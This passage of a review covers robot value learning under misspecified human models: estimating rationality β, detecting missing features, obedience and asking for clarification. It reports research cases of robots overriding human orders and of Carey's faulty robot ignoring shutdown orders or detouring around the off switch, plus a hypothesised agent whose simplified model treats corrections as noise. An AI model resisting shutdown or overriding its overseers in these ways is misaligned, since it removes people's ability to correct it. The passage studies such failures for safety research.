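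Calibration also makes the choice of λ unimportant, because changing it rescales new and old values of β alike. But if the assumed random scatter is far too wide or far too narrow, w approaches 1 and the robot goes back to learning from everything. The researchers had no automatic way to calibrate the method, so someone setting up such a robot would have to collect labelled pushes.

There is some reason to err on the low side when β is uncertain. In simulations with several types of feedback, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that underestimating β did less harm than overestimating it. Too high a value makes the robot overconfident in a small set of rewards and prone to overfitting to the person's mistakes.

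A robot can correctly detect that its model is misspecified and still not know what to fix. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a low β could mean that a feature is missing or that the robot learned it badly. For example, a robot might learn to avoid a laptop while a vase is on it. When someone later moves the laptop, the robot doesn't know whether to avoid the laptop or the vase. If it adds a new feature every time its confidence falls, the list of features will keep growing, and accidental fits will become more likely.

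A single β also assumes that the person attends equally to everything she cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β. Someone who cares about the laptop may still pass it at varying distances because she is concentrating on keeping a cup upright. If β for the laptop feature is close to 0, any weight on that feature fits her demonstrations equally well, as every θ did in the original method. Merker and colleagues call this underspecification and look for it in features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The variation alone can't show whether she was indifferent to the laptop or concentrating on the cup. Their method also takes the list of relevant features as given, so it doesn't detect a missing one.

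## Ignoring, obeying or asking: what unexplained input means for value learning (2017–2026)

Low confidence in its human model makes a quadcopter more cautious, but it only makes a robot arm learn less. When a person pushes the arm away from her body, the arm no longer learns something false about the table, but it may return to its original path as soon as she lets go.

### Three responses to low confidence

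Bobu and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the right response depends on the setting, and they described three settings. When a person and a robot are working together, such as carrying something, the robot can stop and ask what she means. It does this if the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ. In the earlier example of a push with two bad explanations, β = 0 was more probable than the high value under both hypotheses, so the robot would stop.

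A robot that works close to someone and is occasionally pushed could apply the same test but ignore the push and continue. It could instead plan from its updated belief without a threshold, as described earlier. It would then still ignore a push that it can't explain at all, but a partly explained push would have some effect. The experiment in which people taught the arm by pushing it used an approximation of this method without a threshold, so it offers no evidence on how people would react to a robot that stopped and asked.

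Ignoring unexplained input is harder to defend than obeying it or asking about it. A low β means that the robot can't tell what the person wants, but what she wants may still be important. When the arm is close to her body, she may well be pushing it to protect herself.

### The case for obedience

Three years earlier, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about input that a robot can't explain. Dragan co-wrote both papers. In the 2017 model, a person orders an action at each step. The robot treats the orders as evidence about θ, and can carry out each one or do something else.

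A robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying, because people make mistakes and a robot that has learned θ from many orders can avoid some of them. Milli and colleagues prove that the ideal robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the ideal robot always obeys only if the person never makes a mistake.

Missing features can reverse this. If a person gives an order for a reason the robot can't represent, the order looks like a mistake and the robot may override it. In simulations with ten possible actions, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and they could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the always-obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few, although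 this makes remaining gaps harder to detect.

They also propose a test for missing features. Suppose a robot knows only about the cup's height and can choose a low, middle or high path. The person orders the middle path because it passes farthest from her face. A positive weight on height makes the low path best, and a negative weight makes the high path best. No weight makes the middle path the robot's first choice, so her order is a sign that the robot is missing a feature.

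The robot begins by obeying a fixed number of orders. For each one, it finds the weights that best fit that order alone and checks whether they would have led it to choose the ordered action. They nearly always would if the robot's model were complete, so if the share of matches is not close to 1, the robot keeps obeying from then on. In simulations with ten trial orders, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when no features were missing.

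Bobu and colleagues and Milli and colleagues both look for human input that no hypothesis explains, but Bobu's method then gives that input less influence, while Milli's gives it more. This is partly because Milli and colleagues were deciding what the robot should do next, while Bobu and colleagues were mainly deciding what it should learn. Obedience is also easier to define for an order, which names an action, than for a push, which doesn't specify what the robot's arm should do after the person lets go.

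### How a wrong model can undo an off switch

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a standard definition of a corrigible AI system as one that "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". Value learning, in which a machine infers what people want instead of receiving a fixed objective, seems to give the machine a reason to cooperate. If it is unsure what people want, an order to shut down is evidence that its plan is bad.

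Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that this reason to obey exists only if the order carries information about which actions are valuable. If the machine attributes the order to β = 0, the order carries no such information, so a machine that complied only because of what it could learn would have no reason to obey.

Carey's own example is a programming error. A robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and only the human knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot values the risky option at 2 or 54 and prefers it whatever it learns about θ. This causes the loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative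 whatever the human orders.

Suppose the human can order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has set off towards the risky option. The faulty robot still expects to gain by continuing, so it ignores the order. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the human can ask for the safe option and shut the robot down if it does anything else, which yields 0.9 on average. But if another route to the risky option avoids the point where the button works, the faulty robot takes it and the loss returns. Carey also considers giving the robot, when it shuts down, exactly the reward it would have expected from continuing. That removes its reason to ignore the order, but the robot will still avoid the button if a detour offers even a tiny gain.

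Estimating β would not be enough to prevent this loss. An order to choose the safe option is never the best order under the faulty formula, so such an order would probably lower the robot's confidence. But if the robot then kept its prior belief, it would still choose the risky option, because the formula favours that option for both values of θ. Low confidence would help only if it made the robot defer to the human.

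Some model errors would not lower the robot's confidence. Carey describes a robot whose model treats two different actions as one. The human always chooses the better action, so the robot's predictions appear perfect, but when the robot starts acting, it always performs the worse one. It would pass Milli and colleagues' test, and its estimate of β would presumably be high. If the better action were shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

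Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that programmers can verify, not on the whole model being right. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove or avoid the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible within value learning but does not provide one.

### Yielding without learning

Discounting a correction conflicts with human control only if learning is the robot's sole reason to yield, and a robot can yield without learning. The arm already gives way while the woman is pushing it, whatever its estimate of β. When she lets go, it could hold still. It could also follow the bent path it calculated to interpret her push for the rest of that run, without changing its weights. She would have more room this time, and the robot would not learn anything false about tables.

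This is a good reply to the objection, but designers would have to add what it describes. A robot that chooses every movement by minimising expected cost will return to its old path if its belief has not changed. Carey's detours show that a separate rule for yielding can also fail if the planner gains by avoiding the situations in which the rule applies. Yielding to everything is also risky. Milli and colleagues give the example of a child who accidentally turns on a self-driving car's manual mode.

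Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, built a system in which low confidence does lead to yielding. A person steers a simulated robot arm from a keyboard, and the robot helps if it recognises the task. It estimates β for each task it knows and blends her command with its own, giving her this share of the control:

person's share = the smaller of 1 and 1/β

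Here β is the value for the most likely known task. If β is 4, the person has 25% of the control, and if β is 1 or less, the person has all of it.

Zurek and colleagues compared this confidence rule with one based on the probability of the most likely task. When the arm moved towards a goal that the robot didn't know, the probability of one of the known goals quickly rose to 1, because the robot was comparing it only with other wrong goals. The probability rule would have taken all control away from the person, while the confidence rule left her in full control. The robot could then ask for demonstrations of the new task, add it to its list and help with it next time.

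Handing over control works here because the person is already steering. A robot arm working autonomously beside someone needs a different safe fallback. If a machine acts faster than people can follow, there may be no one ready to take over.

Value learning is also harder if a system can change its own hypothesis space. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes an agent that simplifies its model to do better on a narrow measure of performance. The agent may remove distinctions that don't matter for that measure but are needed to represent ideas such as consent or harm. People's corrections about those ideas would then "register as noise". The paper presents this as a theoretical possibility and does not claim to have shown it in deployed systems. If this did happen, discounting unexplained input would make the problem worse, because the agent would ignore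 the corrections that could reveal what it had lost.

### Teaching the missing feature

A robot can also keep a push it doesn't understand and return to it later. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the robot asks for feature traces when β is below a threshold. These are short movements that start where the missing feature is strong and end where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person places the arm above the laptop and moves it away until she is comfortable with the distance.

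The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the trace, so each pair of points provides a comparison. A trace with 21 points gives 210 comparisons, so a few traces are enough to train a small neural network that calculates the new feature. The robot adds this feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and learns from it in the usual way. This produced rewards that generalised better than those learned from full demonstrations, with much less human input.

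The method depends on the person knowing what she was trying to correct and on the robot recording the relevant facts about the scene. Even with 27 position values and the orientation of the robot's hand, accidental correlations made it hard to train on positions and orientations together, so the researchers report results for one or the other. A later version, in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), also has people teach features one at a time before demonstrating the whole task.

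### Naming the doubtful feature

Merker and colleagues deal instead with underspecification, where the robot has the right feature but the demonstrator neglects it. They treat unusually wide variation in a feature as a sign of neglect. Because what counts as unusual differs between features, they simulate demonstrators who do and don't attend to each one, and fit a chi-squared distribution to the variances in each case.

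Suppose the observed variance in distance from the laptop is four times as common among simulated demonstrators who ignored the laptop as among those who attended to it. If both were equally likely beforehand, there is now an 80% chance that the demonstrator ignored the laptop. A language model first removes features that a typical person would not care about in the task. The method then makes this comparison for every combination of the remaining features and selects the most probable one.

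The robot then names the doubtful feature with a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations. When it relearns the weights, it uses a low β for the laptop feature in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones. It does the reverse for the other features. Each set of demonstrations therefore mainly affects the weights of the features the robot infers the person was paying attention to.

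In simulation, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about features at random. But the simulated demonstrators followed the method's own assumptions, with a separate β for each feature.

In a study with a real arm, the robot had a fixed initial set of demonstrations that contained too little information about one feature, distance from a person or from a laptop. Twelve people gave new demonstrations after the robot asked without guidance, first showed them what it had learned, or named the feature. The researchers combined the new demonstrations with the initial set and measured the change in the true reward of the paths the robot rated best, scaled so that the best and worst test paths differ by 1.

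| Request | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| No guidance | −0.018 |
| After watching the robot | −0.016 |
| Feature named, with separate β values | +0.021 |
| Feature named, without separate β values | −0.017 |

Only the named request with separate β values improved the reward, and by only about 2% of the range. The last row suggests that naming the feature alone did little. When the researchers applied separate β values to all three kinds of request, the differences were no longer significant, though the trend still favoured the named request. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the robot information about what the person was attending to, rather than from better demonstrations. The request still matters, because outside an experiment the robot would have little basis for those β values unless it told the person where to focus. After only watching the robot, people often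 misidentified the feature that needed attention.

The researchers ensured that the robot always named the correct feature, so the study did not test detection with real people. If the robot named the wrong feature, it would discount the original demonstrations for one that the person had taught well. Participants had also learned all four goals in advance, so the study could not test whether the method distinguishes neglect from indifference. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future robot could first ask whether the feature matters. Naming the feature did not significantly reduce people's workload. Five of the twelve participants preferred requests that named it, and another five preferred watching the robot.

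### Asking for a choice instead

Asking for another demonstration makes more work for someone who has already had trouble giving one. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) instead have the robot show the person two paths and ask which they prefer. The robot keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about well-covered features, discards what they implied about doubtful ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then chooses the pair of paths for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Most of that uncertainty is now about the doubtful features, so the paths tend to differ in those.

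In simulation, this beat a standard method for choosing questions by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, across all 20 combinations of scenes and neglected features. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four questions in one kitchen scene where the demonstrations had neglected two particular features. The robot used its own diagnosis in these tests and started at a disadvantage when it wrongly treated a well-taught feature as doubtful.

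Telling the person which feature to consider has a drawback too. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance rose during the first few questions and then declined. Answers that consider only the laptop help the robot learn to avoid it, but not how to weigh that against keeping the cup upright.

Another twelve people answered ten questions for each task in a simulated scene. Revising the starting belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than expected from their separate effects. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and reduced workload. But the researchers again gave the robot the correct list of doubtful features. On a standard questionnaire, these participants reported much less physical effort than the people who gave demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but overall workload did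 not differ significantly.

### Adding a feature in words

Neither of these methods helps if the feature she cares about is not on the robot's list. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) addresses that case. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model judges whether the robot's existing features cover what she means. If they don't, it proposes a new feature and writes the code to calculate it. It can also broaden a feature, such as from laptops to all electronics, or remove an irrelevant one. The robot still learns the weights from demonstrations.

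In simple navigation tasks where the only problem was a missing feature, the method and an earlier one that could only add features both reached the maximum score of 1.00. When the robot also had to broaden one feature and remove another, the method scored 0.99, compared with 0.69 to 0.83 for the alternatives. Twelve people then typed corrections for simulated robot arms over five rounds. They rated the method significantly better than the add-only one at performing the task and understanding their intent.

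The method doesn't estimate β, and it needs a sentence as input, so it can't interpret a silent push. A robot could combine the two approaches by asking the person what she meant when its confidence is low after a push. Her answer would help only if the robot's description of the scene contained enough information to calculate the new feature.

The researchers also chose the preferences that participants conveyed through their corrections, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and these are easy to guess with a language model. The paper acknowledges that the model's common sense fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences, which are also the ones a designer is least likely to have included in the robot's features.
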